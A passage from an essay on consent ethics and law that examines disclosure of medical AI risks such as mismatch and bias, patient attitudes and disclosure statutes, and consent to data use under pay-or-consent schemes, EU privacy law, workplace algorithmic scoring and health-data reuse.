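A 2015 study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues clearly illustrates Kiener's second risk, which he calls a "mismatch". Their models predicted which patients were likely to die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. The models rated patients with asthma as lower risk than patients without it. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors knew this and usually treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died.

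Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 in 100 patients without asthma die. Among asthmatics, 20 in 100 would die with ordinary care, but only 5 in 100 die with the intensive care they usually get. For asthmatics, the hospital's records contain only the last figure, so a model trained on these records correctly predicts that asthmatics die half as often as other patients. But if a doctor relies on this prediction to send an asthmatic home, the patient loses the intensive care that kept his risk low, and that risk rises to 20 in 100.

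The philosopher Alex John London calls such a model "actuarially correct", because it accurately predicts how patients fare under standard practice. Its predictions are wrong for a patient who won't receive that care. Caruana's team found the problem because they could read the rules in one of their models. Doctors might never notice it in a black-box system.

One could object that this is only a "meta-risk", a risk that the risk estimate is wrong, and that doctors don't tell patients the clinical research behind their advice might be flawed. Kiener agrees that doctors can normally leave meta-risks out, but he gives two reasons for treating AI differently. First, AI estimates are increasingly personalised. He thinks doctors should tell patients this, because people tend to assume that general statistics don't apply to them, but doctors who mention this advantage should also mention how a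 personalised estimate can fail. Second, hospitals in a pandemic depart from the practice on which developers trained the model, so doctors know that its estimates are less reliable than usual.

The pandemic argument is convincing but has little to do with AI, since a doctor relying on an ordinary pre-pandemic study would have to give her patients the same caveat. The argument about personalised estimates has more to do with AI, and it supports a specific warning much better than a general one. If the doctor says "this estimate assumes that you are getting the usual asthma treatment", the patient may be able to tell her that he isn't, whereas he can't do much with a warning that AI sometimes makes mistakes. In the pneumonia case, the hospital should stop using the prediction to send asthmatics home, because warning them wouldn't make it any safer for them to be there.

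In 2020 Kiener conceded that there was little data on how likely mismatches were, but he expected the risk to become inherent in some procedures once AI began to choose drug doses or surgical movements. Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, describe systems that monitor the depth of anaesthesia and set the dose themselves, although these were still experimental when they wrote.

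### Bias, and who answers for it

AI can become biased because its training data represent some patients poorly. Kiener's example is that black women with breast cancer were less likely than white women to be tested for high-risk mutations, despite a similar risk of carrying them. A system that depends on those test results is more likely to estimate the risk wrongly for black patients. AI can also learn bias from doctors' decisions. If doctors overlook heart attacks in older women with unusual symptoms, the system may also fail to recommend the right test for these women. Shaw and colleagues mention that AI is more likely to miss skin cancer in people with darker skin.

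But human doctors are biased too, and nobody expects them to disclose it. Kiener's first reply appeals to "automation bias", an unjustified reliance on machines over human judgement. He argues that patients know doctors have prejudices but are likely to think machines don't, so silence about biased AI encourages a false belief.

Recent experiments make it doubtful that patients trust machines too much. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. On a five-point scale, people rated the doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 when the advertisement did not mention AI, and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it did. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found a much larger effect among 1,762 American adults. On a scale from 0 to 1,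 willingness to seek help from a doctor averaged 0.50 when the description did not mention AI, 0.34 when it said the doctor used AI moderately, and about 0.30 when it said he used it extensively. The description gave ChatGPT as an example, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

A weaker form of Kiener's reply still holds. People can distrust AI without suspecting that it works less well for black patients or older women. Many also don't know that doctors use it. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026), only 43% of 313 patients in a public hospital system had heard of AI for diagnosing disease, though just 5% of the people invited took part. A patient who assumes that a doctor alone interpreted his scan also has a false belief, but about who made the judgement.

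Kiener's second reply is about responsibility. If a doctor's own prejudice harms a patient, he can complain about what she did. But if a biased AI system harms him even though she met every professional standard, Kiener thinks the harm is a risk of the procedure rather than a result of her decisions. A patient who validly consents takes on responsibility for this risk and gives up any later complaint about it. Since he gives up more than he would with a human doctor's bias, the doctor has to tell him about the risk of AI bias.

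Nobody can knowingly accept a risk they have never heard of, but consenting to a procedure probably doesn't mean giving up a complaint about discrimination. Suppose a doctor tells a black woman that a system is less accurate for black women, and she agrees to its use because nothing better is available. She has permitted the procedure and, at most, given up a complaint against the doctor. She hasn't excused the company that trained the system on too few people like her, or the hospital that bought it.

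Kiener's later work also suggests that the patient gives up less than this. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), he assumed for the sake of argument that AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. But in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he argued that the usual problem is an "abundance" of responsible people. The Institute for Ethics in Technology reports that he develops this view in his book *Moral Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

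The argument starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener generalises this as "strict moral answerability", which means that a person must answer for a harm, even without being at fault, if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. When medical AI misdiagnoses someone, many of the people who developed, tested and used it are likely to meet both conditions.

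Strictly speaking, this is compatible with the 2020 paper. Answering for a harm is different from being to blame for it, so a patient might give up a complaint of wrongdoing and still be owed an explanation. But in 2020 Kiener described responsibility as moving from the doctor to the patient, and in 2024 he rejected the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others. On the 2024 view, a patient's consent should leave the doctor just as answerable as before, because she still used the system and still had a duty to guard against misdiagnosis. Kiener does not draw this conclusion himself, but if it is right, his second reply about bias is much weaker.

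Some philosophers reject strict answerability. David Shoemaker thinks the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement of his. Kiener admits that having an abundance of answerable people creates a dilemma, since holding everyone to account is impractical and singling out a few people is arbitrary. A patient will naturally turn to his doctor, who may know less than anyone else involved about why the system failed.

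### How much disclosure is enough?

The law professor Glenn Cohen seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published the same year as Kiener's paper. He imagines a doctor who recommends prostate surgery because of an AI system's analysis and explains everything about the operation except the AI's role. On his reading of American law, doctors are generally not liable for leaving this out. The law might require more if the patient asks about AI, if the system is especially opaque, if it has an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to cut costs rather than improve care. Cohen is mostly describing the law and Kiener is arguing about ethics, so they could both be right.

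Shaw and colleagues, who write about Switzerland, think that doctors need not mention AI that merely supports their decisions, such as a program that checks for drug interactions, any more than they mention other software. But they want explicit consent when the system makes the decision itself, and think consent is especially important when doctors don't fully understand its recommendations. One of their cases is software that predicts a future heart-rhythm disorder from a recording in which the rhythm is still normal. The doctor can't verify the prediction, and acting on it means prescribing lifelong blood thinners, which increase the risk of bleeding. Kiener would surely agree about this case. Shaw and colleagues add that if AI provides better care, doctors may have to tell patients when they are not using it. Kiener's comparison of two treatments implies the same.

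Some professionals think even limited disclosure goes too far. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also get permission for each type of suture. The comparison fits the drug-interaction checker but not the heart software, which could lead to someone taking medication for life. Of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* (2026), 10 said patients should be informed and able to consent, while 5 saw no need for disclosure if a radiologist reviews the results.

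*AI in Medicine*, from the Max Planck Institute for Social Law and Social Policy, summarises legal scholar Christian Günther's 2024 book on the law in the UK and California. Günther warns that AI may replace human expertise without patients noticing, and may settle ethically significant questions without involving them. A doctor could disclose all three of Kiener's risks without addressing the second problem. *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* (Giacobello, 2025) puts opacity first among the risks that doctors should share with patients, because it prevents doctors from explaining the reasons behind a decision.

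### What patients want and what the law requires

Most people say they want to know when AI is used in their care. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,021 American adults in 2023. About 63% said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important to them, and 5% said it was not true at all. The 21 patient advisers in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026), most of them highly educated, supported informing patients more strongly than letting them opt out. They gave an average of 4.48 out of 5 to the statement that all patients should be informed about how AI is used, but 3.33 to the need for an opt-out. The heart patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025)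 cared much more about AI in diagnosis and surgery than in scheduling. These findings concern the use of AI, so they don't show whether patients want to hear about input attacks or mismatches.

The effect of disclosure on trust depends partly on what the AI does. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. Average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In a second experiment with 570 people, the gap appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when she first made her own assessment. Willingness to follow her advice did not differ significantly in either experiment. A doctor who discloses AI use could therefore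 also say whether she made her own assessment before seeing the AI's output, because this bears on whether the AI's errors influenced her.

Disclosure can also be brief. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025) reports that telling patients AI had drafted a message did not greatly reduce their satisfaction, and that they preferred the shortest disclosure statement offered.

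Chen and Cui's results suggest that disclosure could drive patients away, as doctors might still fear. On the standard that Kiener takes from *Montgomery*, this counts in favour of disclosure, because people evidently consider the use of AI relevant if knowing about it would change which doctor they choose. If their distrust is mistaken, the doctor has reason to explain why she uses AI rather than hide it.

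American states have begun to require disclosure by statute. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, makes practitioners tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes. Civil penalties reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. A second Texas law took effect in January 2026. According to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, it requires providers who use AI in treatment to give a plain-language notice by the date of treatment, except in emergencies.

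California's duty is narrower. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, requires clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health to say so and explain how to reach a human. The duty doesn't apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. It also wouldn't cover a model that only predicts who will die of pneumonia, because such a model doesn't write to patients. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the main duty as existing law in August 2026.

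None of these three laws requires doctors to explain particular risks, so a doctor could comply with all of them without mentioning bias or mismatch. California's exemption also relies on reviewers to notice problems in a message, but they may well miss bias, because a biased recommendation can look reasonable on its own.

### When silence abuses trust

A doctor's silence about AI may also violate Kiener's Trusted Partner principle, if the doctor could not admit to it without causing justified resentment. This application goes beyond his disclosure paper. Not every failure to disclose a risk can violate the principle, because then all uninformed consent would also be involuntary, and there would be no need for separate conditions of informed and voluntary consent. An abuse of trust must involve something more, most likely the doctor's reason for staying silent.

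Suppose a doctor never mentions her drug-interaction software because it doesn't occur to her that anyone would care. A patient who found out probably wouldn't mind. Now suppose she knows that a patient distrusts AI, and she conceals her use of an AI diagnostic system because he might refuse it. She is using her superior knowledge to take a decision away from him, and he could justifiably resent this if he found out. On ICCJ, his consent would be involuntary as well as uninformed, even if the system's diagnosis was correct.

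ICCJ adds the most when the doctor has disclosed every significant risk. A system might be safe and accurate, but its manufacturer might secretly pay the doctor for each patient she persuades to accept it. Kiener's disclosure test covers only risks, so she may have told the patient enough to pass it. But she could not reveal the payments without causing justified resentment, so she violates Trusted Partner.

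The theory is more lenient towards a doctor who doesn't know that the hospital's imaging software contains AI. Her patient's consent may be uninformed, but she hasn't abused his trust. If she ought to have found out, she is more like the surgeon in Neglect, who should have noticed that his patient was under threat.

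## Consent to data use and algorithmic decisions: the pay-or-consent choice

Kiener's three principles rest on doctors' duties, and he has recently begun to work out what recipients of consent owe people outside medicine.

Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, ask when economic pressure makes a contract voidable, meaning that the person under pressure may cancel it or let it stand. They build on Pufendorf's idea that a recipient can disqualify himself. To hold you to an agreement, the recipient needs the authority to make demands of you, which he has only if he respected your ability to decide for yourself when he got you to agree. If he bullied you into it, you still agreed, but he has lost the standing to insist on it. Kiener and Patterson compare him to a police officer who tortures a suspect into confessing and then can't use the confession.

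The conduct that disqualifies someone depends on the relationship. Businesses may bargain hard with each other, but a business disqualifies itself if it withholds money it owes a supplier to force a discount. Even mild pressure can disqualify a trustee, because the beneficiary depends on him for protection. Employers, who fall somewhere in between, may make demands related to the job but may not threaten dismissal to extract unrelated concessions. A business dealing with consumers must not use high-pressure tactics or exploit their lack of expertise. Even a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which would be fine between two companies, may disqualify a business that makes it to a consumer.

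Kiener and Patterson leave open whether duress makes consent involuntary, as ICCJ implies, or leaves it voluntary but useless to the person who exerted the pressure. They don't discuss personal data or algorithms, and the applied chapters of Kiener's book are all medical. The verdicts below extend the theory and are not Kiener's.

### Pay or accept

Suppose a social network that has been free for ten years gives its users a choice. They can pay €10 a month, or they can let the company use their posts, photos and clicks to target advertising and train AI models. Anyone who does neither loses access. Mia doesn't want to pay, so she agrees to the data use.

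The company is the recipient of Mia's consent. Kiener and Patterson hold firms and individuals to the same standard, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the company dealt with her in person. If the company passes her data to an outside AI developer, the developer is a second recipient, and her consent could be valid towards one and invalid towards the other. Some of the pressure on Mia comes from all her friends using the network, which isn't a threat anyone has made. But the company wrote the ultimatum, so it can't blame a third party for it.

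Mia is a consumer, so the company must at least not pressure her unduly or exploit her ignorance. Some people think it owes her much more. The American law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding a lot of personal data are "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. On that view, even mild pressure could make Mia's consent involuntary. But a fiduciary must put the beneficiary's interests first, and it's hard to see how a company that makes its money from targeted advertising could do that.

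Mia's claims determine whether refusing deprives her of anything she was entitled to. If she has only a consumer's ordinary claims, she isn't entitled to a free social network, and the company could close the site tomorrow. Its proposal is then an offer, like the million pounds for the sofa, and her consent is voluntary. If she also has a claim that companies not profile her without her agreement and not charge her for refusing, the €10 fee is a penalty for exercising a right. Her consent is then involuntary, even though the screen, the fee and her state of mind are the same as in the first case.

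The company has a right to close the site, but it could be misusing that right, like Roger in Blackmail. Kiener and Patterson discuss *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke*, in which the court found duress because a creditor had used the threat of an unrelated criminal prosecution to collect a debt. Whether the fee is improper leverage of this kind depends on its purpose. It looks like a price if it replaces lost advertising income, but like a way to get users to consent if it is set so high that almost nobody pays. When Meta introduced this choice for Facebook and Instagram in Europe in 2023, it charged about €10 a month. CPO Magazine reports that Meta later pledged to cut the fee to €6, after complaints comparing it with the company's usual advertising revenue per user.

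Timing may matter too. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral*, a supplier threatened to stop deliveries that its customer needed for a government contract unless the customer paid more. Kiener and Patterson say the supplier could have asked for the same price before the contract began, but not once the customer depended on it. After ten years of uploading photos, Mia is in a similar position to the customer, unlike a new user. The comparison is imperfect, because the supplier had promised to deliver and the company may never have promised to keep the network free. Still, the company would have a much better case if it let Mia take her photos and contacts elsewhere.

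Finally, the design of the screen can make consent involuntary even if the fee is fair. The company might show the screen only when Mia is trying to open an urgent message, or ask her again every evening until she is too tired to refuse. Either tactic would exploit weaknesses in her decision-making, which is one of Kiener's examples of illegitimate control.

Mia's consent to advertising seems voluntary if the fee is modest, the screen presents the choice fairly, and she can leave the service and take her photos with her. Her consent to AI training is more doubtful. The company has tied it to advertising, so she can't accept the adverts that pay for the service and refuse the training. Companies often sell things in bundles, but consumers can usually see what they are giving up, whereas Mia can hardly judge what a model might later reveal or imitate.

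On a willingness-based view, the answer would vary between users. Mia's consent would be voluntary if she clicked happily and involuntary if she clicked with enough resentment, and the company could not tell which. On an option-based view, whether her consent was voluntary would depend on whether she had an acceptable alternative. She had one if she could easily afford €10, but a pensioner on a tiny income whose family all use the network may not have one.

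The difference between Mia and the pensioner seems important, and it favours the option-based view. ICCJ can capture it only by giving consumers a claim to an affordable way of refusing. But having a reasonable alternative doesn't always make consent voluntary. Kiener and Patterson imagine a supplier who demands five times the usual price for a part that a manufacturer urgently needs. Paying would be about as bad as missing the deadline, so the manufacturer could reasonably refuse, but Kiener and Patterson still think it acts under duress if it pays. The company therefore can't defend itself just by pointing out that Mia could reasonably have said no.

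### When EU law treats consent as free

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent to the use of personal data must be "freely given". Consent is less likely to count as freely given if there is a clear imbalance of power between the two sides, if the company makes a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need, or if the person can't refuse or withdraw consent without suffering for it. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it.

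Like ICCJ, these rules concern how the company treats the user, not how she feels. But they make an imbalance of power suspect in itself, whereas under ICCJ only its abuse is objectionable. The right to withdraw also goes further than Kiener and Patterson's right to cancel, since Mia can withdraw even if the company did nothing wrong. Withdrawing may not help her much with AI training, because removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult.

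In 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on large platforms that make users pay or consent. According to PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog*, the EDPB said that fees must not be high enough to coerce users into consenting, that people who refuse should not suffer consequences such as exclusion from the service, and that platforms should offer specific choices instead of all-or-nothing ones. The EDPB concluded that consent would usually not be valid if users could only pay or accept behavioural advertising, and it encouraged platforms to add a free version with less intrusive adverts. In effect, the EDPB gives Mia something close to the stronger claim, that saying no should be free.

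Later decisions have mostly gone the same way. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, because Meta had not offered users an equivalent service that used less of their data. Euronews' *Austrian newspaper’s pay or consent model violates EU privacy rules* (2025) reports that in August an Austrian court ruled against the newspaper *Der Standard*, which charged €9.90 a month for access without tracking. A newspaper has much less power over its readers than Meta has over its users, so the problem can't be only the size of the company.

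But regulators haven't agreed to ban the model. Newman (2025) reported that several authorities wanted a ban at a meeting in October 2025, while most would allow the model under certain conditions. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, draft guidelines from the same month would require the largest platforms to get specific and separate consent to combine data from different services, including for training AI. Under that rule, a single "accept" button wouldn't be enough if the company combined data from Mia's network with data from its other services.

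### Training AI without asking

Companies may soon have less reason to ask people for consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One new article would let companies train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest".

The member states at first rejected the article in their draft, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026. In September, business groups complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the latest draft mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital, part of a law's explanatory preamble. But on 21 October the member states agreed on a position that restores the article. The article isn't law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament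 to settle its own position in February, and negotiations can start only after that.

People disagree about how much protection would remain. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, says that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, who could object. Sensitive data, such as health data, could appear in training sets only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the text would in practice create a presumption in the company's favour, even for people who were never its customers. That probably depends on how strictly regulators and courts apply the weighing test.

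If the member states' text becomes law, the network could train on Mia's posts without her consent, but she could object for free. The company would then be charging her €10 a month to avoid something she might be able to stop by objecting. If her objection would have succeeded, she is being made to pay for something she was already entitled to, and on ICCJ her consent is involuntary. A law that makes consent less necessary could therefore make the pay-or-accept screen harder to defend. Mia might also have a moral claim that the law doesn't recognise, and changing the GDPR wouldn't remove it.

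A developer who scrapes Mia's old blog doesn't ask for her consent, so there is no consent to assess for voluntariness and ICCJ doesn't apply. The developer needs some other justification. The law firm Sorainen reports the EDPB's view that scraping personal data remains fully subject to the GDPR.

### An employer and a scoring firm

Suppose a warehouse tells its staff to accept scoring by an outside firm's algorithm or lose their jobs. The firm's app asks each worker to agree, and workers with low scores get fewer shifts. If the algorithm only counts packing errors, the demand is related to the job, and Kiener and Patterson would probably allow it. But if it also analyses the workers' private social media accounts, the employer is using the threat of dismissal to get a concession unrelated to the job, so the workers' consent is involuntary towards the employer.

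Their consent towards the firm depends on the firm's own conduct. Each of Kiener's three ways of obtaining consent by coercion could apply:

- The firm might take part in the coercion, for example by helping the employer to write the ultimatum. If it sold ordinary software and the employer added the threat later without telling it, it did not take part.
- The firm might exploit the coercion. Its app could include a clause letting it use the workers' data to develop other products, which the employer never asked for. This is like the tattooist charging five times his usual price, so the workers' consent to the clause is invalid even if their consent to the scoring is valid.
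- The firm might help the coercion succeed. Perhaps it could switch off the social media analysis for anyone who asks, at little cost to itself, and refuses to do so.

The third possibility depends largely on how great a sacrifice the recipient must make, a question Kiener left open. The firm could lose its biggest client if it switched off the analysis and the employer cancelled the contract. A firm that never finds out whether staff can refuse also resembles the surgeon in Neglect, although it lacks a surgeon's special duties. If the firm has done none of these things, ICCJ implies that the workers' consent towards it is valid, which seems generous to a firm that earns money from every worker the employer threatens.

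The workers are also protected by Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets people refuse to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect them significantly, as losing shifts might. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person gives explicit consent. Even after giving explicit consent, a worker can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company itself makes an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on its score. The same reasoning could apply to the firm that scores the workers.

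"Explicit" describes how clearly someone agrees. A worker can agree clearly because he is afraid of losing his job, so his consent must also be freely given. EU regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because the employer has power over them. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would also have changed Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first draft appeared to drop those changes.

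Workers also need to know how the algorithm treats them before they can challenge it. Turki, in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), notes that Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by requesting their own data. He also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Cornelißen reports that the member states want to make it easier for companies to refuse requests that are unfounded or excessive. For a worker who can't afford a lawyer, a data request may be the only practical way to find out what the firm has done.

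### Reusing health data

Hospitals collect data to treat patients, but researchers and companies may want to use it years later for purposes nobody could have described when it was collected. Asking each patient about each project would be slow, but patients asked only once to permit any use would learn almost nothing about what they were agreeing to.

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed "meta-consent" as a solution. Each person decides in advance how she wants to be asked for consent. She might want a separate request for every commercial project, give broad consent to university research, and refuse all use of her genetic data. She can change these choices later.

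Meta-consent fits Kiener's emphasis on assisting people's decisions, because it lets them choose which decisions deserve their attention. But ICCJ links the validity of consent to a particular recipient, and the patient deals with a hospital, while the eventual user of her data may be a company that doesn't exist yet. The hospital gets her consent in a medical relationship, so Trusted Partner plausibly applies to what it then does with the data. She could justifiably resent its sale to a company she would have refused to deal with, even if her consent settings were broad enough to technically cover the sale.

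Critics doubt that individual consent can be relied on this heavily. The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that people can't manage their privacy one decision at a time, because too many organisations hold their data and the harm often comes from combining it. Meta-consent reduces the number of decisions but doesn't help patients foresee how their data will be combined. Genetic data also reveals facts about relatives who were never asked, and a model trained on data from people who agreed can make predictions about those who refused. If some groups refuse more often than others, the model may work less well for them.

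ICCJ doesn't answer these objections, since it only covers whether the recipient got a given person's consent properly. A patient can freely consent to a use of her data that wrongs her sister, so rules about who may use health data, and for what, have to protect the sister.

The EU has chosen to rely mainly on such rules. Its European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, will let approved users work with health data for research and certain other purposes unless the patient opts out. Most of these provisions will apply from 2029. A patient who never opts out may not have heard of the scheme, so her silence isn't consent. As with scraping, whether the reuse wrongs her depends on whether it needs her consent. Consent seems less likely to be needed when a university is studying a drug's side effects than when a company is building a product to sell.
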